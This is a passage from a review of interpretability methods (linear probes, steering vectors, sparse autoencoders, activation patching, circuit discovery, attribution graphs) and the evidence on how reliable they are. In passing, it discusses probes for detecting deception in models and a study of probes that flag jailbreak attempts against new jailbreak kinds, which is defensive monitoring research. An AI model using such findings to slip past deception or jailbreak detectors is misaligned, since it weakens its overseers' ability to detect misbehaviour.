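Jack Merullo and colleagues studied when linear codes appear, using relations such as a country and its capital, or a company and its chief executive. They found linear codes for pairs that often occur together in the training text, but not for pairs that rarely do. The field needs more results like this, because they predict where the assumption will fail. The finding is also slightly worrying for alignment researchers, who are often interested in rare behaviour.

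### How many features fit in one layer

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out how many neurons a layer needs to store features in superposition, the overlapping arrangement that *Zoom In* proposed.

They split the hypothesis into two claims. *Linear representation* means that the activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. *Linear accessibility* means that a linear probe can recover those strengths. Suppose there are m possible features, at most k of which are present in any one text. Ignoring constants, the number of neurons needed is about:

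- k × log(m/k) if the features are stored linearly and read by any method
- k² × log m if a linear probe must read them too

They also prove that the k² formula is close to the best possible. Because m appears only inside a logarithm in both formulas, a layer can store exponentially more features than it has neurons. The number of neurons needed rises much faster with the number of features present at once. With a million possible features, going from 10 present to 100 multiplies the first formula by about 8 and the second by 100.

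A probe for one feature also responds slightly to every other feature present because their directions overlap. If k other features are present, each overlap has to be about k times smaller. Random directions in d dimensions overlap by roughly 1/√d, so making the overlap k times smaller takes k² times as many neurons.

Garg and colleagues show what linear codes *could* do, but they assume linear representation and don't test it on a model. Still, they remove the objection that directions could never hold enough concepts, and they distinguish the two claims, which are often treated as the same.

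The direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction that stores it. Suppose a model with two neurons stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). The probe (1, −1) reads "cat" perfectly, because it gives 1 for the cat direction and 0 for the happy direction. The probe (0, 1) likewise reads "happy". But using the cat probe as a steering vector would add two units of "cat" and remove one of "happy", because (1, −1) is twice the cat direction minus the happy direction.

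So a probe that detects deception accurately may not be a good way to reduce it. Averaging the differences between paired examples avoids this mistake, provided the pairs differ only in the intended concept.

### Why steering is unreliable

Braun tested steering vectors on Llama 2-7B-Chat, an older model from Meta, using 36 sets of questions about an AI assistant's attitudes and behaviour. He built each vector from 250 pairs of answers and tested it on 500 new questions. The vectors worked on average, but they pushed the model away from the intended answer in about a third of cases, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the question set.

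An average can hide such failures. If a behaviour corresponds to +1 along some axis for two questions and −1 for a third, the mean is +1/3, and adding it pushes the third question the wrong way. Braun measured how well the individual differences agreed with their average, using the cosine of the angle between them. When they agreed more closely, the average effect was larger and fewer questions moved the wrong way. Steering also worked better where the activations for the two answers were clearly separated along the steering direction.

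This gives researchers an easy way to check a vector before they rely on it. Braun also concludes that a fixed push is too simple for behaviours the model represents non-linearly. That may be right, but low agreement could have other causes. For example, a set of questions may mix several behaviours under one name. Earlier work on the same data also found that part of the problem came from models preferring certain answers, such as "A" over "B".

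He also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. None was clearly best, and each moved between 29% and 43% of the answers the wrong way. The resulting vectors for the same behaviour were often very different, with cosines from 0.07 (almost at right angles) to 0.86. If each behaviour had one true direction, different prompts should have produced vectors closer to it. But the vectors differed partly because some prompts already contained the answer and others didn't, so the model was doing a different task when it was measured.

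Other researchers attribute steering failures to what happens after the activation is pushed. In *Why Steering Works* (2026), a stronger push moves the activation further from the region the model normally uses, and the model's output gets worse. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) suggests that later layers pull a disturbed activation back towards a natural one, so a small push may fade while a large one may move the model into a different state. Both explanations are compatible with the concept being linear. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) acknowledges that it is unclear precisely why steering works, which makes its failures hard to interpret.

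Some toolmakers are already dropping the assumption that concepts are directions. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) attributes both the appeal and the limits of the usual averaging method to the linear representation hypothesis, and cites growing evidence of curved structure. So the assumption is open to revision, even though averaging is still the standard method.

Braun's thesis also shows how easily a linear tool can produce falsely reassuring results. For behaviours that were hard to steer, activations from the two kinds of answer overlapped along the steering direction, but a trained linear classifier separated them almost completely. This separation is little evidence that the model had a linear code that averaging had missed, because Braun measured it on the same 1,000 activations he had used to train the classifier. Each activation had 4,096 numbers, and with so many dimensions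 a linear classifier can separate almost any 1,000 points, whatever their labels. Retraining the classifier on shuffled labels would have revealed this problem.

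## Sparse autoencoders and published feature libraries

A linear probe can find a concept only after somebody has named it and labelled examples. Alignment researchers also want to find things in a model that nobody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer a way to do this by learning a long list of directions from a model's activations without labels. They became very popular after 2023, but many of the tests researchers have run on them since early 2025 have had discouraging results.

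### Superposition and how an SAE tries to undo it

SAEs are meant to undo superposition, which *Zoom In* proposed as the reason why one neuron can respond to unrelated things. Language models have such neurons too, and Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes one that is active for both academic citations and Korean text. As a formula, superposition makes an activation x a weighted sum of feature directions f:

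x = a1f1 + a2f2 + … + amfm

Here m, the number of features, is much larger than the number of neurons, and nearly all the strengths a are zero for any one piece of text.

An SAE is a small neural network that tries to recover the directions and strengths from the activations alone. Its first part, the encoder, computes a long list of numbers z:

z = σ(W x + c)

Here W and c are learned weights, and σ sets most of the results to zero. Each number in the list is a *latent*. The second part, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the latents that aren't zero:

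x̂ = z1d1 + z2d2 + … + zmdm + b

The directions d are the SAE's *dictionary*. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss as small as possible, on average, over millions of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z1 + z2 + … + zm)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using latents, weighted by λ. Some designs replace the penalty with a limit on how many latents can be used. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the k strongest latents for each token (a word or piece of a word).

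Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, and also 5 times the third. Both reconstructions are exact, but the sparsity penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the single latent.

Using a sparse autoencoder means assuming that features are directions, that a layer's activation is a sum of them, and that only a few are present at a time. Training produces a dictionary even if these assumptions are false. If they are true, the dictionary may still be wrong, because the sparsest description of an activation isn't necessarily the one the network uses. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a large, sparse dictionary of nearly perpendicular directions isn't guaranteed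 to match human concepts. Researchers usually call latents "features", which makes it easy to forget that they may not match.

### What the shared libraries made cheap

In October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which they used SAEs to split the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features. A month earlier, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues had applied the same idea to small language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). At that point, anyone who wanted to study an SAE had to train one and work out what its latents responded to. Researchers could soon rely on shared resources for most of this work.

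| Resource | Date | What it made cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source training libraries | By 2024 | Training a new SAE |
| Neuronpedia, a website | March 2024 | Looking up a latent and the texts that activate it |
| Gemma Scope, SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models | August 2024 | Studying large SAEs without training any |
| SAEBench, a set of standard tests | 2025 | Comparing a new design with older ones |
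| Gemma Scope 2, for the Gemma 3 models | December 2025 | The same for newer models |

With an open-source library, researchers can train an SAE with 73,728 latents for a small model in about 12 hours on one data-centre chip. Gemma Scope lets them skip this step by providing SAEs that are already trained, some with about a million latents. It also lets two teams refer to the same latent by number, which they couldn't do if each had trained its own SAE.

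People who use the libraries adopt some of their makers' choices along with the software. Someone who downloads a Gemma Scope SAE gets a dictionary whose size and training other people chose, and someone who reads its labels on Neuronpedia starts from the assumption that each latent stands for something. In much the same way, cancer laboratories that ordered probes by post took on part of a theory with them.

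### What researchers have found with SAEs

The first SAEs had latents for DNA sequences, legal language and Arabic text. In 2024, researchers trained SAEs on models as large as Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models and strengthened it to make a chatbot that brought the bridge into every answer. A larger SAE had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked.

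Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) make the best-developed argument for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Position*. They distinguish acting on a known concept, such as detecting flattery or making a model mention a bridge, from discovering unknown ones, such as which concepts make people click on a headline. They argue that SAEs have mostly disappointed on the first kind of task and done well on the second.

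They give two main examples of discovery. In one, researchers trained SAEs on news headlines and speeches in Congress, then looked for latents that predicted clicks or a speaker's party. These latents included "protests or actions of dissent" and "criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress". In the other, researchers at Anthropic used a method closely related to the SAE to list the concepts a model represents while it adds numbers or writes a poem. One latent responds to the Byzantine Empire in English, French and Spanish, so it seems to respond to the meaning rather than a particular word.

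Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have named it beforehand as the answer to their question, even if the concept itself is familiar, like surprise. A list of such concepts is still useful to an auditor who doesn't know what is biasing a model, and a linear probe can't produce one.

But the two examples support different claims. A concept that predicts clicks on new headlines is a valid discovery even if the language model doesn't use that concept as a unit, because the study is about headlines. A claim about how a model writes poetry is about the model itself, so it needs a further test, such as changing the latent and seeing whether the poem changes as expected. Success with headlines is therefore good evidence that SAEs generate useful hypotheses, but rather weak evidence that networks are made of SAE latents.

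### SAEs on models that have learned nothing

If latents reveal what a model has learned, an SAE should do much worse on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on three kinds of random ones:

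- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but keeping the trained *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input

As a control, they also gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so the same word never had the same input twice.

In one version of *automatic interpretability* scoring, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE, basing each description on texts that activated the latent. It was then given texts with some tokens marked and used only the description to judge which markings were correct. On the largest model, the scores for the random and trained versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and random models' reconstruction scores were also much closer to each other than to the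 control's.

A random network can produce interpretable latents because it still receives meaningful text. Each token is represented by its own list of numbers, and random layers scramble these lists without erasing the differences between them. An SAE can then find a latent that responds to "file" or "nature", and a description such as "the word *file*" is easy to write and check.

Heap and colleagues support this explanation by measuring how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as it should if those layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in random models. This result is also the best reply for defenders of SAEs, because it shows that the latents did differ between trained and random models even though the standard score didn't reflect the difference. Heap and colleagues even suggest that the SAEs may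 have faithfully described the simple computation that a random network performs.

That reply defends the SAE but not most of the evidence people had offered for it. A high interpretability score had seemed to show that researchers had recovered something the model learned, but a large model with random weights can get a similar score.

SAEs did better in other comparisons. In chess-playing models, they extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues think language is unusual because meaningful words are already rare and separate in the input, whereas a chess concept like a fork can come up often. Their scores also differed more between random and trained models when the models were small.

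### No single correct dictionary

Many researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find the true list of a model's features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say that such a list would have to be unique, complete and made of parts that don't divide further. They compared eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, and two SAEs from Gemma Scope.

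"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether SAEs are complete by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a procedure it calls stitching. If reconstruction improved, the added latent carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. If reconstruction got worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the added latent duplicated it. Both results were common, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete, and the larger ones used part of their extra capacity to represent the same information in finer detail.

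"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" describes training a second SAE on the first one's dictionary to see whether its latents divide further. The latent for "Einstein" split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

The sparsity penalty helps explain this. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small SAE can learn six latents and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger one can learn all nine combinations and use a single "blue square" latent. If the two original directions are at right angles and both have strength 1, the combined direction needs strength √2, so the penalty falls from 2λ to about 1.41λ. The larger SAE then has nine latents for the network's six features, and its reconstruction is no better.

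The Einstein result warrants some caution, because the second SAE would have returned a sparse set of parts for any dictionary. The more convincing evidence is that these parts resembled the latents of smaller SAEs, which Leask and colleagues had trained separately on the model's activations.

Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. A defender of SAEs could argue that nobody needs canonical units, since a way of dividing a network only has to suit its purpose. But anyone who wants to certify that a model has no dangerous feature would be checking a list that depends on the dictionary size they chose.

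### Comparisons with simpler methods

A dictionary can be useful without being unique, so researchers next tested whether SAEs did practical jobs better than older methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task, they trained one probe on an SAE's latents and others directly on the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They focused on difficult conditions (few examples, very unequal classes or wrong labels), where a ready-made list of concepts should help most.

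The SAE probes beat ordinary methods on some individual tasks. But when Kantamneni and colleagues added them to a set of ordinary methods and picked the best for each task, the results were not consistently better than with the ordinary methods alone. SAEs also looked promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods did about as well. In a blog post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team says promising results repeatedly "initially tricked" them, and the advantage disappeared once they had worked hard on a baseline. They had wanted SAEs to do better, which makes the negative result more credible.

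A second study, AxBench by Wu and colleagues, covered both detection and steering. Peng and colleagues describe its design. AxBench used texts generated to include or exclude each of 500 concepts. Four simple methods, including a linear probe and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than the SAE did. For steering, a model had to answer a user's question fluently while bringing in a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and another model judged the answers. Prompting and further training both worked better than turning up the best SAE latent.

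Peng and colleagues reply that these losses are unsurprising. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so a probe on its latents starts at a disadvantage. Prompting does well at steering because companies train their models to follow instructions. They also cite newer studies in which SAEs do better on known concepts, especially when cost matters.

The reply about information holds only when there is plenty of good data. With few examples, discarding irrelevant information can help a classifier, and Kantamneni and colleagues had hoped to find this advantage.

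Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had released Gemma Scope, looked for the same advantage in a safety task. For *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to recognize harmful requests, including those that use *jailbreaks*, tricks that get around a model's safety training, and then tested the probes on new kinds of jailbreak. A probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should hold up better on these because it should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data.

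The SAE probes did worse than ordinary linear probes, which performed almost perfectly and needed very little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority, at least for now.

The experiment was well chosen, because people want to detect harmful requests, but its baseline was almost perfect, which left very little room for any other method to do better. The team also knew the concept in advance, so the result doesn't count against Peng and colleagues' position. Strong baselines also help researchers judge the tasks themselves. For example, researchers had demonstrated SAEs by using them to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guesses people's professions, but simply deleting gendered words from the text works well.

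### Latents that miss what they should detect

When people look up a latent, they see texts that activate it, but not similar texts that don't. A latent for harmful requests may fire only on harmful requests and still fail to fire on many of them.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 texts that activated a latent, asked it for 10 similar ones and counted how many of the new texts also activated the latent. In a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents, most latents activated reliably on the new texts. But of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 (about 6%) activated on half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. Human judges couldn't tell 79% of the texts that didn't activate the latent from the originals, close to the 83% for texts that did.

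Those figures cover only part of the dictionary. Tian and colleagues had to leave out nearly 8,000 of the 10,000 latents they sampled, because these fired too rarely or stopped firing when the texts were shortened. They also found that larger SAEs missed more on average, across seven designs.

In TopK SAEs, whether latents stay active when a text is reworded seems to depend more on how many latents are allowed to be active than on dictionary size. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, rewrote texts without changing their meaning and checked which latents stayed active. When they raised the limit from 32 to 128 latents per token, the share of rare latents that stayed active fell from 64.5% to 49.7%, even though reconstruction improved. Common latents were much more stable. Many rare latents had barely ranked high enough to be active, so a small change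 in wording was enough to deactivate them.

Some of these misses may be correct, since a rare latent might represent a particular phrase that the rewriting removed. Huang and colleagues also found a partial fix, an extra training objective that keeps a text's active latents ranked above their nearest rivals after rewording. It raised the survival of rare latents by 8.8 percentage points with little effect on reconstruction, so at least part of the problem comes from the training method and isn't inherent in SAEs.

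### Random parts inside the SAE

Whereas Heap and colleagues had randomized the model, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomized parts of the SAE in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026). They also ran a planted-truth test, in which researchers know the right answer because they planted it.

For the planted-truth test, they made artificial activations with 100 neurons and 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four popular SAE designs and told each SAE the correct number of features and the correct number active. This gave the SAEs an advantage, because nobody knows either number for a real model. They measured reconstruction by *explained variance*, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the average activation. They measured recovery by looking for dictionary directions that closely matched the planted ones.

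| Design | Features recovered, all equally common | Features recovered, some much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

In the second setting, which is more realistic, all four designs had an explained variance of about 0.71, but three of them found only about 220 to 290 of the 3,200 features, nearly all common ones. The most common features appeared about 20,000 times as often as the rarest, so an SAE that learns a few hundred common features can reconstruct most of the data. Differences in frequency can't explain the results in the first setting, where every feature was equally common. There, BatchTopK had an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. It had found a different set of directions that added up to roughly the right activations.

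Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because it sets a strict limit for each activation, whereas BatchTopK limits the average over a batch, which leaves more room for other solutions.

One objection is that the artificial layer was unusually crowded, with one active feature for every 5 neurons. In the team's main experiment on a real model, the SAEs used one latent for every 14 neurons. The artificial features also occurred independently, whereas real features occur together, so the team repeated the comparison on a separate artificial benchmark with related features. TopK again did best, with an average match of 0.64 between true and learned directions, compared with 0.32 for BatchTopK at the same limit.

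On real activations, from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they compared normal SAEs with three handicapped versions. One kept a random decoder throughout training, so its dictionary was arbitrary. Another kept a random encoder, so training could change how strongly a latent had to respond before it counted as active, but not which pattern it responded to. The "soft-frozen" version could adjust its dictionary, provided each direction kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs, averaged over three runs:

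| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing test uses the single latent that best predicts a concept. In the causal editing test, researchers might transfer some latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model says Paris is in Japan but still says people there speak French. On automatic interpretability, the soft-frozen version scored 0.87 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. Guessing would score 0.5 on both interpretability and probing, so the restricted versions achieved most of the trained SAE's improvement over chance on those tests.

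Korznikov and colleagues' summary, that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, is a little too strong because they chose the best baseline separately for each measure. The soft-frozen version matched the trained SAE on causal editing but was clearly behind on probing, and the random decoder was the other way round. Across the 30 comparisons in their full results, the trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20. Only about 30% of the random encoder's latents had interpretability scores above 0.7.

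The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a cosine of 0.6 with another direction at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a layer with 2,304 neurons, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent therefore can't align exactly with a feature, but it can partially align with one far more closely than a random direction would, and its encoder is free to learn when that feature is present. Raising the minimum cosine with the starting point to 0.95 reduces the possible 0.6 to about 0.31. Causal editing then fell only modestly, from 0.73 to 0.68, so partial alignment explains some of the result but probably not most of it.

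The causal editing score is also weak because it averages two results, whether the intended fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same. An edit that does nothing fails the first test and passes the second, so it should score about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one handicapped SAE explained none of the variance, and probing with it did no better than chance. It still scored 0.49 on causal editing, compared with 0.53 for the fully trained version. The close scores on that model mainly show that the measure barely distinguishes a working SAE from a broken one.

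TopK's success with planted features did not carry over either, since handicapped TopK SAEs also came close to the trained one on Gemma. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that its advantage came from the artificial setup. They may be right, but the scores could also be the same if TopK had found more of Gemma's real features and the measures couldn't detect it. This second explanation fits their main argument at least as well, because they describe the study as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. They would count it as better evidence of real learning if a new design clearly beat all three handicapped versions.

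### How reliable the benchmarks are

If the standard scores are weak evidence about features, they may also be a poor way to choose between designs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six of the tests in SAEBench. He ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked scores during training, and compared some of the scores with the ground truth on artificial data.

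Two of the six metrics failed badly. TPP switches off the latents tied to one category, such as a profession, and checks whether the classifier for that category loses more accuracy than the others. SCR checks whether switching off latents can remove a bias from a classifier. At some settings, both scores got worse as an SAE trained for longer, so a nearly untrained SAE scored better than a finished one. At one TPP setting, the average score was 0.094, and two single runs had to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful.

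The other tests were better, though few could separate similar designs. When Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each, only 7 of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than chance. On several of the other measures, a different variant won in each of the three training runs. Chanin points out that the field improves its designs through small comparisons like these, with later work building on whichever variant won. In Arthur's terms, the early leads could come from random noise.

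His figures also help interpret the handicapped SAEs' scores, since he measured noise on an SAE from the same layer of the same model. Differences in interpretability score above about 0.016 exceed the noise, so the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is probably real. For probing with one latent, the threshold is 0.035, so the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 might be noise.

A defender of SAEBench can point out that it has already improved. Its maintainers later added the test that Chanin found most reliable, which is based on the 113 tasks Kantamneni and colleagues assembled for their negative study. On this test, a difference of only 0.004 to 0.008 between two runs on the same SAE is enough to count. Chanin's comparison with known truth was also limited to artificial data, where he couldn't test automatic interpretability or causal editing.

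SAEs for image models have similar problems. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the automatic interpretability score to images. One model captioned each patch of an image, and a language model guessed from the captions what a latent responded to. A language model then used the guess to predict the latent's activity on other images. They checked the method in a user study and compared it with the usual measures for image SAEs, such as reconstruction, sparsity and dictionary coherence. These measures did not correlate with one another or with the new score.

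This could mean that most of the measures are bad, or that "interpretable" covers several different things. Chiaburu and colleagues' view is closer to the second. Their own score also depends on the captions, so a latent for a texture may score low if the captioning model has no words for that texture. Either way, reporting only the most favourable measure can make almost any image SAE look good.

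### How long the null baselines took

Bricken and colleagues published the first null baseline alongside the tool, in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained an SAE on a version of their one-layer model with random weights. Many of its latents responded to single tokens, and they could make little sense of the rest. They reasonably concluded that training the model had created richer structure than the text alone would produce.

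The check did not become routine as SAEs spread to larger models.

| Null baseline | Date | Months after *Towards Monosemanticity* |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer language model with random weights | October 2023 | 0 |
| Chess models with random weights | 2024 | 14 at most |
| Language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with random weights | January 2025 | About 15 |
| SAEs with random parts | February 2026 | 28 |

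The delay probably happened because the first check came out well, so repeating it on each new model seemed unnecessary. Expense and training time don't explain it, since Pythia's untrained weights were free to download and a handicapped SAE takes about as long to train as a normal one. Heap and colleagues found that the gap between trained and random models narrows as models get larger, so the early result was correct for a one-layer model but misleading about the models that people went on to study.

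Fifteen months is short compared with the 16 years between the 2003 study of the serotonin gene and the comparison of candidate genes with the rest of the genome. The shared libraries partly explain the shorter gap, because they made criticism easier too. Leask and colleagues, Tian and colleagues, and Chanin all used SAEs from Gemma Scope. One of Tian's co-authors had no institutional affiliation, and Tian was still at school.

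## Circuit-finding tools and the assumption that behaviour is localised

An SAE gives researchers a list of a model's possible parts but doesn't explain how the parts work together. *Zoom In* proposed that features connect into circuits, and since 2022 researchers have built tools that search language models for these circuits. Most of this work assumes *circuit locality*, meaning that a small, separable part of the network produces a given behaviour.

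People who think a behaviour is localised in a small part of a network usually assume that the part can produce the behaviour on its own, that the network can't produce it without that part, and that no other part would do as well. Experiments have given much better support to the claim that a small part can be enough than to the claims that it is necessary or unique.

### Activation patching

Each layer of a language model such as GPT-2 contains several *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an *MLP*, a block of ordinary neurons that works on one token at a time. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total that all later components take as input. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and an edge from each node to every later one. In most work on language models, a circuit is a small piece of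 this graph. *Zoom In* had used a finer division, with features as the nodes.

Activation patching tests whether a component matters by replacing its activation with one from a different prompt. GPT-2 small usually continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To test one attention head, a researcher can:

1. Run the model on this sentence and subtract its score for "John" from its score for "Mary". The result is the *logit difference* (logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities).
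2. Run the model on a similar sentence with three unrelated names, such as Gary, Nora and Naomi, and save the head's activation.
3. Run the first sentence again, but with the saved activation in place of the head's own.
4. Measure the logit difference again.

A large drop means the head carried information the model needed to choose Mary. Because the two sentences have the same grammar, patching removes information about who did what but keeps the information that a name should come next. Researchers can instead replace an activation with zeros or with its average over many sentences. All these replacements are forms of *ablation*.

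### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. They started at the output, found the heads that affected it directly, then looked for the heads that affected those, and so on back to the input.

In their account, some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the "name mover" heads away from John. The name movers then attend to the remaining name and copy it. The full circuit has 26 heads and makes up 1.1% of the total if each head is counted separately at each token. When Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, the logit difference was still 87% of the full model's.

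The account also led to a prediction. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, an extra sentence that repeats "Mary" should cause more errors. With such a sentence, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. An extra sentence that repeated "John" had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit, but the prediction could easily have failed.

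Their other tests went less well. When they knocked out all the name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because heads that normally did something else took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. They then looked for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. Random sets revealed little, but a deliberate search found some that left the circuit's logit difference 3.09 away from the model's, a large gap given that the model's normal logit difference is 3.56. So the circuit still left out much of what the model can use.

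### When either of two parts will do

The backup heads are an example of a general problem with testing one component at a time. Suppose one network can produce an output with either component A or component B, and both are working. A second network needs both.

| What the researcher removes | Output if either is enough | Output if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Correct | Correct |
| A only | Correct | Wrong |
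| B only | Correct | Wrong |
| A and B | Wrong | Wrong |

In the first network, removing either A or B alone does not change the output. A researcher who tests each component separately would report that neither matters, although the output depends entirely on these two.

Patching can also go in the other direction, with the researcher starting from a run in which components A and B are both broken and restoring one. If either component is enough, this method finds both, because restoring A or B alone repairs the output. It misses both in the second network, where restoring only one does not repair the output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) makes the same point about chains of components that all have to work, where removal finds every component but restoration finds only the last.

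Testing combinations would solve the problem, but there are too many to test them all. GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

Wang and colleagues found another case in the MLPs, which they otherwise left out of their analysis. Knocking out any single MLP after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of them after the first made the model unable to do the task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), Chen, Jin and colleagues report a similar pattern for three edges in GPT-2. With any one removed, the model was still right at least 99.8% of the time, but with any two removed, it was right only about 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This is a little odd because the three edges form a single chain from input to output, so removing one should already block it. The extra damage must come from other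 routes that use the same edges.

### Automating the search

Finding the indirect-object circuit took a lot of skilled work. Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the patching experiments in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their program, ACDC, starts at the model's output and works backwards through the graph. At each edge, it replaces the information the edge carries with information from a corrupted prompt and measures how much the model's predictions change. If the change is smaller than a threshold, it deletes the edge permanently. The remaining edges are the circuit.

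ACDC recovered most of a circuit that researchers had found by hand. This is encouraging, but both methods rely on patching, so an error introduced by patching could affect both results.

If either of two components, A or B, is enough to produce the output, ACDC gives a misleading answer. Suppose it tests A first. Removing A changes nothing, so ACDC deletes it. Removing B then makes the output fail, so ACDC keeps B and reports it as the circuit. Had it started with B, it would have reported A. Chen and colleagues measured this effect by shuffling the order in which ACDC visits the heads within each layer, which should make no difference. The circuits for the indirect-object task had 353 edges on average. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one run, only 174 appeared in every run.

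Later methods are faster. One uses the model's gradients to estimate the importance of all the edges at once, and others train on-off switches for the edges.

Free software made these experiments routine. TransformerLens, a library that Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022, lets researchers read and replace a model's activations, and others have built packages for finding and testing circuits that work with it. The shared code also concentrated research on a narrow set of cases. Chen and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2, a model from 2019, because it was the only one that all the earlier circuit tools supported. They also call the indirect-object task the most widely used in the field. Each new study of GPT-2 on this task makes the next one easier to compare, much as in Arthur's model, so much of the evidence about circuits in language models concerns one small model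 and one kind of sentence.

### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced a different method, which uses learned features as the nodes instead of whole heads and MLPs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to build an *attribution graph* for a single prompt:

1. Train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the SAE whose features stand in for the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
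2. Run the prompt, and add an "error node" wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's. Fix each head's attention pattern, meaning which earlier tokens it looks at, as it was in the original run.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output.
4. Delete the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.
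5. Group similar features under a label, then suppress or swap the groups in the original model to see whether it reacts as the graph predicts.

The contribution in the third step is a product:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the earlier feature's activity and w(s→t) is the weight of its connection to the later one. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 2. If a "say a capital" feature contributes another 1.2, the total is 3.2. The contributions can be added because the method holds the attention patterns fixed.

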